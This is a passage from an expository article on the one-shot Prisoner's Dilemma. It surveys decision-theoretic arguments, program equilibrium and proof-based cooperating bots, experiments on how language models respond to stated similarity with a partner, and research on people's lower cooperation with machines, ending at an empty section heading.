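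Evidential decision theory leads to the same conclusion. On this theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken. If it learns that it has cooperated, it can infer that its copy has too, so it will get 3 points. If it learns that it has defected, it can infer that its copy has also defected, so it will get only 1.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the action with the best expected effects. One copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so each copy should treat the other's move as fixed, though unknown, and defect.

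In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick had published ten years earlier. In that problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both.

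Newcomb's problem becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma when a second player replaces the predictor. Each player can take $1,000 or leave it, and receives $1 million if the other player leaves theirs.

| | The other leaves $1,000 | The other takes $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave $1,000** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take $1,000** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The other player's move now replaces the prediction. Taking the $1,000 is defecting, which corresponds to taking both boxes. Lewis thought this was the rational choice in both problems. Fourny (2017) notes that the choice also fits the reasoning behind Nash equilibrium, which treats an agent's choice as independent of the past.

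The other player doesn't have to be a perfect copy for the two theories to disagree. If it makes the same choice with probability p, leaving the money is better news when

1,000,000p > 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p),

which is true when p is above 0.5005. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same calculation requires p to be above 5/7, or about 71%.

### What each side answers

Defenders of cooperation point out that copies who follow their advice get 3 points each, while copies who follow causal decision theory get 1. A causal decision theorist can reply that the cooperators did well only because their partners cooperated, and that each would have got 5 by defecting. Evidential decision theorists answer that no copy could have got 5, because if it had defected, its partner would have defected too.

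Critics also accuse superrational players of magical thinking, for believing that one player's decision can make the other cooperate. Hofstadter denied this. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, he calls the superrational argument "simply a statement of faith that reasoning is universal". The same reasoning leads both players to the same answer, and neither answer causes the other.

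The disagreement is about what an agent should hold fixed when it imagines choosing differently. Causal decision theorists hold the other copy's move fixed, while evidential decision theorists hold fixed that the two moves match. Supporters of a third theory, functional decision theory, say that both copies are running the same calculation and that the agent should choose the best output for it, which leads to cooperation, as evidential decision theory does.

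The economist Ken Binmore raised a different objection, that a rational player has to cope with opponents who reason differently. Barasz and colleagues quote his comparison of superrational players to a bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that the play would have won if the opponents had played correctly. This is a strong objection to assuming that strangers will think alike. When Hofstadter invited 20 friends to play a game of this kind by letter, 14 defected. The objection is much weaker for real copies, because an agent that knows it is playing its own program doesn't need to assume that all rational players think alike.

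### Programs that read each other's code

Causal decision theorists can also cooperate if each player can inspect how the other will decide. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code and returns a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

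Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 3 points each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1 point. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

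A player who changes their program causes the other program to defect, so this argument doesn't depend on treating one's own choice as evidence of the other's. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the ability to read each other's code makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

CliqueBot is fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the original defect against it, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Two versions of CliqueBot written in different programming languages would also defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to know in advance which programs belong on it.

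A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues avoid this regress with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no other program can exploit it.

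It is less obvious what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the question. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" for some statement X can also prove X itself. A consistent system can therefore prove that sentence only for statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect it to be able to do so for every statement.

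Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. Any proof of the combined statement "A and B" supplies a proof of each part.
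4. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.
5. The formal system can prove step 4 from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

This argument does not require the two programs to have identical code. They can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different proof systems.

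It matters that FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect sounds more generous, but two such programs defect against each other. The proof is the same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when this program meets a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length. FairBot defects, and the other program cooperates and gets the worst payoff. They checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

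FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although FairBot could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. In their example, a person with a cold is in a sort of Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus. The virus could defect by mutating into something worse, but it almost certainly won't, and nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows each program's own move.

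| Program | Against an exact copy | Against the same rule in different code | Against a permanent cooperator | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot also cooperates with FairBot. But no program, including PrudentBot, could be the best against every opponent, because for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

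Barasz and colleagues don't think their results show that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot games. Their programs need a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may need extremely long computations. Duclaux and colleagues also proved what their programs would do, because running the searches would be impractical. Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large neural network will do.

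Language models could read each other's programs without proving anything about them. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that models can write programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses models as approximate interpreters of code. But a model's reading of a program is only an informed guess, so it doesn't give the protection against exploitation that FairBot gets from a proof.

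### Seeing only part of the other program

Agents will usually know something about each other without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which of eight programs it was facing. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would want to cooperate with.

They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that this information removed. In one set of simulations, where programs needed to be 80% confident, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs needed to be certain, only full transparency was enough for cooperation. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and the payoffs, so they aren't estimates for real agents.

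Duclaux and colleagues also proved, more generally, that if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move, the only stable outcomes are those of the original one-shot game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing an agent before dealing with it is therefore useful only if the agent can't behave well in the test and differently afterwards.

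The information can be as simple as one number. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), each player submits an agent that sees a number measuring how different the two agents are, with some random error. The agent cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold its player chose. In the paper's main example, the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1.

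If both players choose a threshold of 1, the number never exceeds it, so both agents cooperate and earn 3 points. If one player lowers their threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more often, this creates a gap of 0.1. That player's agent then defects 20% of the time, which gains the player 0.2 points on average, but the other agent defects 10% of the time, which loses the player 0.3. The player ends up with 2.9 points instead of 3.

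Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, agents that see only a single number for how different they are can sustain every cooperative outcome they could by reading each other's code. Getting agents to learn to cooperate this way is harder. Agents that started with random behavior and took turns learning the best response to each other usually ended up defecting, much like the naive learners in the repeated game. They reached partial cooperation if they had first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and to do their best against random opponents.

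### How similar is similar enough?

Two language model agents are exact copies only if they share the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines an equilibrium for agents that are only somewhat alike. If one player switches to a different strategy, the other makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise keeps its original strategy. Two players using the same strategy are in a similarity equilibrium if neither expects to gain from any switch, given the chance that the other will switch too.

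When b is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players are exact copies and must choose whichever shared strategy gives them the highest payoff.

Take the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and suppose both players cooperate. Each gets 2. A player who switches to defection gets 1 if the other switches too and 3 if the other continues to cooperate, so the expected payoff is

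b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b.

This is no better than 2 when b is at least 0.5. With letters in place of numbers, the condition is

b ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right-hand side is the same as in the threshold for repeated play, but for a different reason. In a repeated game, δ is the chance of another round, in which the partner can retaliate. Here b is the chance that the partner defects in the same round, without having seen or reacted to anything. A causal decision theorist would accept the chance of later retaliation as a reason to cooperate, but not the chance of defection in the same round.

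Mutual defection is always an equilibrium in the repeated game, but not always in the similarity model. In the similarity model, a player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 2b points instead of 1. Switching is therefore better when b is above 0.5, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.

The simple formula isn't always sufficient, because a player can also switch to defecting only occasionally. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this doesn't change the threshold of 0.5. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula still gives 0.5, but each occasional defection gains the player 2 points, and with probability b the partner defects equally often, which loses the player 3 points each time. Cooperation is then stable only if b is at least two thirds.

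### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models reason in this way. They told nine models to maximise their own points in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They also told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage that varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Each model played ten times at each level.

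When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in seven of ten games, then fell back to none. GPT-4o, the oldest model, mixed the two moves throughout.

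The models' written reasoning contains both sides of the philosophical dispute. In one answer at 80% similarity, Claude calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points on average and defecting 1.4. At 100% similarity, it argued that both players would see that defection was dominant and therefore defect. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way. In these answers, the models used the similarity to predict the other player's move only after settling on defection, and did not consider what the other player would do if they settled on cooperation.

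The cooperative models seem to have acted out of self-interest rather than kindness. Kundu and colleagues used another model to classify the players' reasoning, which mostly focused on maximising their own points and rarely mentioned the total for both. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers.

Changing the payoffs also had roughly the effects the theory predicts. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperation, which lowered the threshold to 0.2 or 0.1, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost fully at similarities between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made little difference, unlike in the experiment by Han and colleagues. With more reasoning, Gemini switched sharply from defection to cooperation at about 50% similarity.

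The wording still mattered for some models. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the agents were "different", Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0%. The word "similar" is ambiguous. A 60% similarity could mean a 60% chance of making the same move and a 40% chance of making the opposite one, in which case cooperation is worthwhile with these payoffs only above 75% similarity. Claude used this interpretation in its calculation at 80% similarity. Other models assumed that a partner who didn't copy them would defect, which puts the threshold at 50%.

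Later models may be more inclined to cooperate with similar agents. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favorably.

### Similarity in coin tosses

So far, Kundu and colleagues had made up the percentages. They next told five of the models that the score came from a particular test both agents had taken. Some tests were relevant to the game, such as a set of decision theory questions. Two were deliberately worthless. An outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, and the score was the percentage of results that matched.

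A match between two random sequences of coin flips or dice rolls is no evidence of how another agent will play, but Gemini and Claude cooperated more when more of the flips or rolls matched. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised these similarity scores as noise, but when the match was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Just being told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable made Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperate in some games.

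This weakens the case that the models were reasoning evidentially. An evidential reasoner should cooperate only if its own choice is evidence about its partner's. It might expect another copy of the same model to respond to the coin tosses in the same way, but that would be a reason to cooperate at any percentage. The models may instead have learned to associate the word "similar" with cooperation. People can make a comparable mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

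Anyone who can fake a high score may also be able to exploit an agent by getting it to cooperate and then defecting.

Real scores have a related problem. Kundu and colleagues measured similarity between the five models on four tests, first by counting matching answers and then by asking each model to judge the others' answers and reasoning. They gave the models these scores and had them play each other. The table shows the average payoff, which is 1 for mutual defection and 2 for mutual cooperation.

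| Test behind the score | Score from matching answers | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Decision theory questions | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Expert-level exam questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The models gave very different answers to the exam questions, so the matching score was low and they nearly always defected. But when the models judged their similarity themselves, they rated it much higher and cooperated more.

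The higher payoffs in this table don't show that the scores predicted a partner's behavior well. The models agreed on most of the moral and personality questions, yet GPT-5.4 mini defected at every stated level of similarity, even 100%. A model that cooperates with it because of a high score gets nothing. A player needs to know whether its partner responds to similarity the same way it does, and two agents can differ on that even if they agree about almost everything else.

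### Agents that predict themselves

An agent might also infer how similar its partner is to itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that do this by treating themselves as part of the world they try to predict.

An ordinary learning agent models its surroundings and chooses its own actions separately. Meulemans and colleagues use the term "embedded agent" for one that considers many possible worlds, each containing the agent and everyone else. It predicts its own actions along with the rest of the world, so what it learns about itself can change what it expects of others.

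For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its partner runs the same program and a 40% chance that its partner always defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points on average. Defecting is worth 1 point, because the partner then defects in either case. So the agent cooperates, even though no one gave it a similarity score. If it thought the chance of a shared program was below 50%, it would defect.

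Meulemans and colleagues also give a reason for such an agent to expect some similarity from the start. Their ideal agent gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones, because part of the description covers both similar agents. They argue that similarities are also common in reality, because agents either share an origin, such as the same base model, or have found the same solution to a problem.

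They prove that embedded agents will come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", provided that the true world is among the possibilities they consider. In this equilibrium, each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are related to those of others. The ideal version considers every world that a computer could simulate, so nobody could build it. But Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance to language models, which learn to predict both their own words and other people's. According to Kundu and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up tested language model agents that inferred their similarity from records of earlier play.

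The word "subjective" matters because an agent may keep cooperating in the belief that its partner would defect whenever it did. If the agent never defects, it may never find out whether that belief is true.

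## How do people treat machine partners?

A payoff matrix lists each player's points but not whether the player is a person or a program. People may care about a stranger's points but not a program's. The same matrix can then be a game of Chicken with the stranger and a Prisoner's Dilemma with the program, so it can make sense to cooperate with the stranger and defect against the program.

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. They disagree about its causes, and some recent experiments don't find it.

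### Telling people that the partner is a bot

In 2018, Jacob Crandall and colleagues published experiments in which learning algorithms could send people ready-made messages. According to Anwar and Georgalos, the messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation and brought it close to the level between two people. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues add in *Algorithm exploitation* (2021) that people cooperated with the algorithms only while they believed their partner was human.

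In a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a person or a bot, after being told either the truth or a lie about which it was. They cooperated far less with the bot when they knew it was a bot.

A developer could therefore get more cooperation by hiding that an agent is a machine, but that would deceive people. Karpus and colleagues warn that if people can't tell whether a partner is human, they may start exploiting other people too.

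### Three explanations

People might cooperate less with machines for at least three reasons, and each needs a different test.

| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| People expect machines to defect | Show people that the machine has already cooperated, then let them choose |
| People doubt that anyone benefits from a machine's points | Keep the machine the same and change who receives its earnings |
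| People feel no guilt about exploiting a machine | Pay the earnings to a person in every case, and compare human and machine partners |

Karpus and colleagues designed their 2021 experiments to test the first explanation. In their Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either split the points evenly, with 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so expectations about what the first player will do can't affect the choice.

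Participants recruited in the United States played this game or one of three others once, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same position.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
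| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, but they were much more willing to exploit it in the Trust game. The gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken are less certain because they were statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which counts a difference in just one direction.

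The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 50 points instead of 100, but the partner gets nothing. Anyone who cared most about outscoring the AI would defect, yet 80% of participants cooperated with it. They seem to have exploited the AI in the other games because doing so earned them more points.

In another game, the partner could take a risk to benefit the participant, with nothing extra to gain. When the partner did, 43% of participants returned the kindness to a person and 22% to an AI. Participants who exploited an AI reported less guilt than those who exploited a person.

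### Who gets the money?

In the main experiments nobody received the AI's earnings, so this doesn't show that people are callous towards machines. In the Trust game, a second player who cooperated gave up 60 cents so that a program could score 70 points. Players who refused had little reason to feel very guilty.

von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, looked at 160 earlier experiments and found that 132 had not told participants what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran an online experiment with 1,198 people that varied who received the money. Participants made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for themselves. In one version the partner did nothing, so there was no behavior to predict. In the other, the partner had first made a kind or unkind move.

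| Partner | Who receives the partner's earnings | Share of generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants don't know | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

People were less generous to a machine that kept its earnings than to a human partner. When another participant received the machine's earnings instead, this difference shrank by about two thirds. People were still less generous to the machine, even though a person now received the money in both cases.

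These results also help to explain the Trust game. von Schenk and colleagues estimated β, the weight people put on a partner's money when they themselves are ahead. A player's utility is then

(1 − β) × own payoff + β × partner's payoff.

In the Trust game, exploiting the partner is worth 100(1 − β) and cooperating is worth 70, so a player should cooperate if β is above 0.3. The average estimate of β was 0.35 for a human partner, about 0.25 for a machine with a human beneficiary, and close to zero for a machine with no beneficiary. These averages come from different people and different games, but they are consistent with a majority of players cooperating with people and a minority cooperating with the AI.

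People may also choose to believe that nobody benefits. Among participants who played without knowing where the money went, 42% said afterwards that nobody received it, compared with 18% of a separate group who read the same instructions but didn't play. The players had a motive to believe this because it made keeping the money easier to justify.

People sometimes cooperate less with a machine than with a human, even when the machine represents a person. In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a person. In one-shot games, they were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human partner. In repeated games of fixed length, they cooperated less with the agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

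Doubt about who benefits is therefore probably not the whole explanation, unless participants didn't believe what they heard about the agent. Similarly, when Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for an institution, people still exploited it in the Trust game.

### Japan and the United States

Karpus and colleagues repeated two of their games with 600 people in Japan. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compares these participants with the earlier American ones.

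| | United States: person | United States: AI | Japan: person | Japan: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

People in Japan cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person. Japan and the United States differed clearly in the Trust game, but the difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be due to chance. The evidence that people in Japan exploit machines less than Americans do is stronger than the evidence that they don't exploit them at all. If the small gap seen in Japan were real, a study of this size would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it.

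Guilt may explain the difference. People who had exploited the AI rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. These averages exclude anyone who cooperated to avoid feeling guilty, so they don't measure how often guilt prevented exploitation.

Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people in Japan may be more likely to imagine a person who gains or loses through the AI. In that case, the guilt would be towards that person rather than the AI. Repeating the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in both countries would help distinguish between the two explanations.

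### When the machine can retaliate

In a repeated game, a machine can respond to being exploited. Anwar and Georgalos had 180 people play seven repeated games each against GPT-5.2, and told them it was an AI. Another 54 people played against each other. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and after each round there was an 80% chance of another.

| Partner | Chat | Participants' cooperation |
|---|---|---|
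| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Person | Before every round | 76% |

GPT-5.2 began almost every game by cooperating. Without chat, cooperation broke down in 64% of games, and the human defected first in nearly all of those games. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of these participants always defected.

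This looks like exploitation, but it was also a poor strategy, because GPT-5.2 mostly behaved like tit-for-tat in the games without chat. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 37 + 0.8 × 17 / 0.2 = 105 points on average, while always cooperating earns 30 / 0.2 = 150. At 8 pence a point, a defector could expect to earn £3.60 less than a cooperator in the one game that counted for payment. Some participants seem to have learned this, as both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three.

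Chat probably helped by letting GPT-5.2 explain how it would play. If so, expectations matter more here than in the one-shot games, but Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask participants what they expected.

One paper concludes that there is no machine penalty, meaning that people don't cooperate less with a machine than with a person, once they can talk to the machine. With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with a person, though the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games. But no human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show that chat removed a penalty. Even with chat, the two groups aren't fully comparable, because people had two minutes to write to the AI but 40 seconds to write to each other, and the groups played at different universities.

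The partner may also have affected people's strategies. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of people who chatted before every round played tit-for-tat against a person, but almost nobody did against GPT-5.2, where unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy. This difference is tentative because the two strategies differ only after someone has defected, and only 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2 in that condition came after a defection.

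### Too nice to the human

A machine that always cooperates may get less cooperation in return. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, ran an experiment with 1,152 students in China. In each of ten rounds, participants exchanged messages with a new partner and then played one Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner was either another participant or a GPT-4 agent with one of three personas:

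- The cooperative agent tried to help its partner, and consistently cooperated.
- The selfish agent pursued its own points, and usually defected.
- The fair agent balanced both players' interests but slightly favored its own. It usually cooperated but sometimes broke its promises.

When participants knew whether their partner was a machine, only fair agents received about as much cooperation as human partners. Participants cooperated less with the cooperative agents, even though they had often agreed to cooperate. The main results were the same when participants knew only that their partner could be a person or a machine.

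Wang and colleagues suggest that fair agents resemble people, who are willing to cooperate but stop when others don't. Participants with fair agents also expected more cooperation from other participants, and these expectations best predicted their own behavior. But the personas affected the agents' messages as well as their moves, so it isn't clear what made the fair ones successful, and an agent that breaks promises at random might not do as well.

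When people could chat with GPT-5.2, it cooperated nearly all the time and still did well. It could punish a partner in later rounds, whereas the cooperative GPT-4 agents met each person only once and never defected. The two experiments suggest that people are most likely to exploit a machine that doesn't punish them for it. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, also found that rewards and punishments reduce the bias against partners whom people assume to be machines.

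In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people cooperated more with simple bots that played tit-for-tat or always cooperated than with one that moved at random. This suggests that people don't always exploit a partner that cooperates unconditionally.

### Learning algorithms as partners

Crandall's experiments showed that a learning algorithm could get people to cooperate. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) later had people play an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against algorithms that imitated people or maximised their own profit. Both the type of opponent and its strategy affected how much people cooperated. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when they faced the profit-maximising algorithm. People may approach such an opponent more strategically, which could lead them to cooperate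 more or less depending on the payoffs.

A learning algorithm may not be cooperative, so defecting against it isn't necessarily exploitation. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people in twelve versions of the repeated game. With the algorithms' standard settings, people cooperated more in all twelve, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With settings that made them explore more, the algorithms cooperated more than people did in games with a high reward for cooperation and a high chance of another round.

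Someone who expects less cooperation from a Q-learner than from a person will therefore often be right. The participants in the 2021 experiments did not have this reason to defect, because their AI partners cooperated as often as people did, and the participants expected them to.

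## What does a payoff matrix leave out?

In the Trust game, Americans cooperated much more with a person than with an AI, although the points were the same, so they must have cared about something besides points. Economists disagree about whether this is a problem for game theory or only for people who mistake points for payoffs. A matrix clearly leaves out how long cooperation takes and which outsiders it affects, but economists mostly disagree about the players' own reasons.

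### If the payoffs already include everything

The economist Ken Binmore, one of the best-known defenders of the matrix, points out in *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007) that payoffs usually aren't money. Anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if they were maximising the average value of something, which economists call utility. Utility can reflect kindness, guilt and loyalty. Two parents who each care only about their own child can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, though neither is selfish.

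On this view, someone who cooperates in an apparent Prisoner's Dilemma is playing a different game. Binmore sees no more paradox in rational players defecting in a real Prisoner's Dilemma than in strong swimmers drowning when someone throws them into a lake with their feet in concrete. He also thinks the game is a poor model of human cooperation in general, because people would never have become social animals if life had been a Prisoner's Dilemma.

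In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) recalls his mother asking what would happen if everybody behaved as badly as he did. He silently answered that he wasn't everybody, and that his behavior wouldn't change anyone else's.

The defence prevents the common mistake of bringing in a new motive, after the matrix is built, to explain why a player should cooperate. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) describes the defence as a separation between modelling a game and analysing it. The modeller should put every motive the players have into the matrix, and nobody may add another during the analysis.

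### How much kindness removes the dilemma?

Suppose both players add a share *a* of the other's points to their own. With points of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player's utilities are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3a | 5a |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + a |

Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator when 3 + 3*a* > 5, that is, when *a* is above 2/3. It is the better reply to a defector when 5*a* > 1 + *a*, that is, when *a* is above 1/4. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *a* is below 1/4, Chicken when *a* is between 1/4 and 2/3, and no dilemma when *a* is above 2/3.

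The two thresholds differ because the defector's gain and the other player's loss both depend on what the other player does. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points and takes 3 from the other player, while defecting against a defector gains 1 and takes 4. If cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by b, both thresholds are c/b. CoopEval's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit this pattern, so the dilemma disappears once *a* passes one half.

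In 1978 the social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut proposed keeping both sets of numbers. Their "given matrix" contains each player's payoffs from a purely self-interested point of view. Their "effective matrix" contains the payoffs people act on after considering other things, such as the partner's outcome. Binmore would call only the effective matrix the game. But keeping the given matrix lets researchers test a claim about motives, by measuring *a* in one task and using it to predict choices in another.

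Psychologists have often asked people to choose between ways of dividing points with a stranger, and then had them play a social dilemma. Daniel Balliet and colleagues combined 82 such results in 2009 and found a correlation of about 0.3 between generous divisions and cooperation. Concern for others carries over from one task to the other, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in cooperation. What players expect of their partners probably explains some of the rest.

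### Can choices reveal the payoffs?

Binmore also holds that payoffs only describe a player's choices. In passages that Lehtinen quotes, Binmore calls it nonsense to say that a player chooses an option because it has the higher utility, since theorists assign the higher utility to whichever option the player would choose.

Lehtinen objects that players choose moves, not outcomes. Row can't choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection, because each outcome also depends on Column's move. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy would rather she accepted than refused, but no choice of his could reveal this preference, because Elizabeth decides whether to accept.

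In *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, Hausman (2015) agrees with Binmore that payoffs should cover everything a player cares about. Unlike Binmore, he treats preferences as states of mind that, together with beliefs, explain choices.

Binmore gets around the problem by asking what a player would do if they knew the other's move. Someone who would defect whichever move the other made should also defect without knowing it. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested all three situations with students in one-shot games. The students cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know.

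Fixed payoffs for the four outcomes can't produce these numbers. If payoffs were fixed, a player who cooperates without knowing the other's move would also be willing to cooperate after learning that the other had cooperated, or after learning that they had defected. At most 3% + 16% = 19% of players would then cooperate without knowing, about half the rate Shafir and Tversky found. Later experiments have found a weaker effect, so it is uncertain how many people play this way.

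If a researcher rewrites the payoffs whenever somebody cooperates, no choice could contradict the researcher's theory. Researchers can't use the same choices both to fill in the payoffs and to test the theory. Lehtinen points out that when a prediction fails, the payoffs may be wrong, the theory of how people play may be wrong, or the players may not be rational.

Binmore's answer, in *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, is that economists should infer a person's utility from choices in some situations and use it to predict choices in others. This is a good standard, but under it the claim that "they were playing another game" needs evidence from outside the game.

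### Sympathy and commitment

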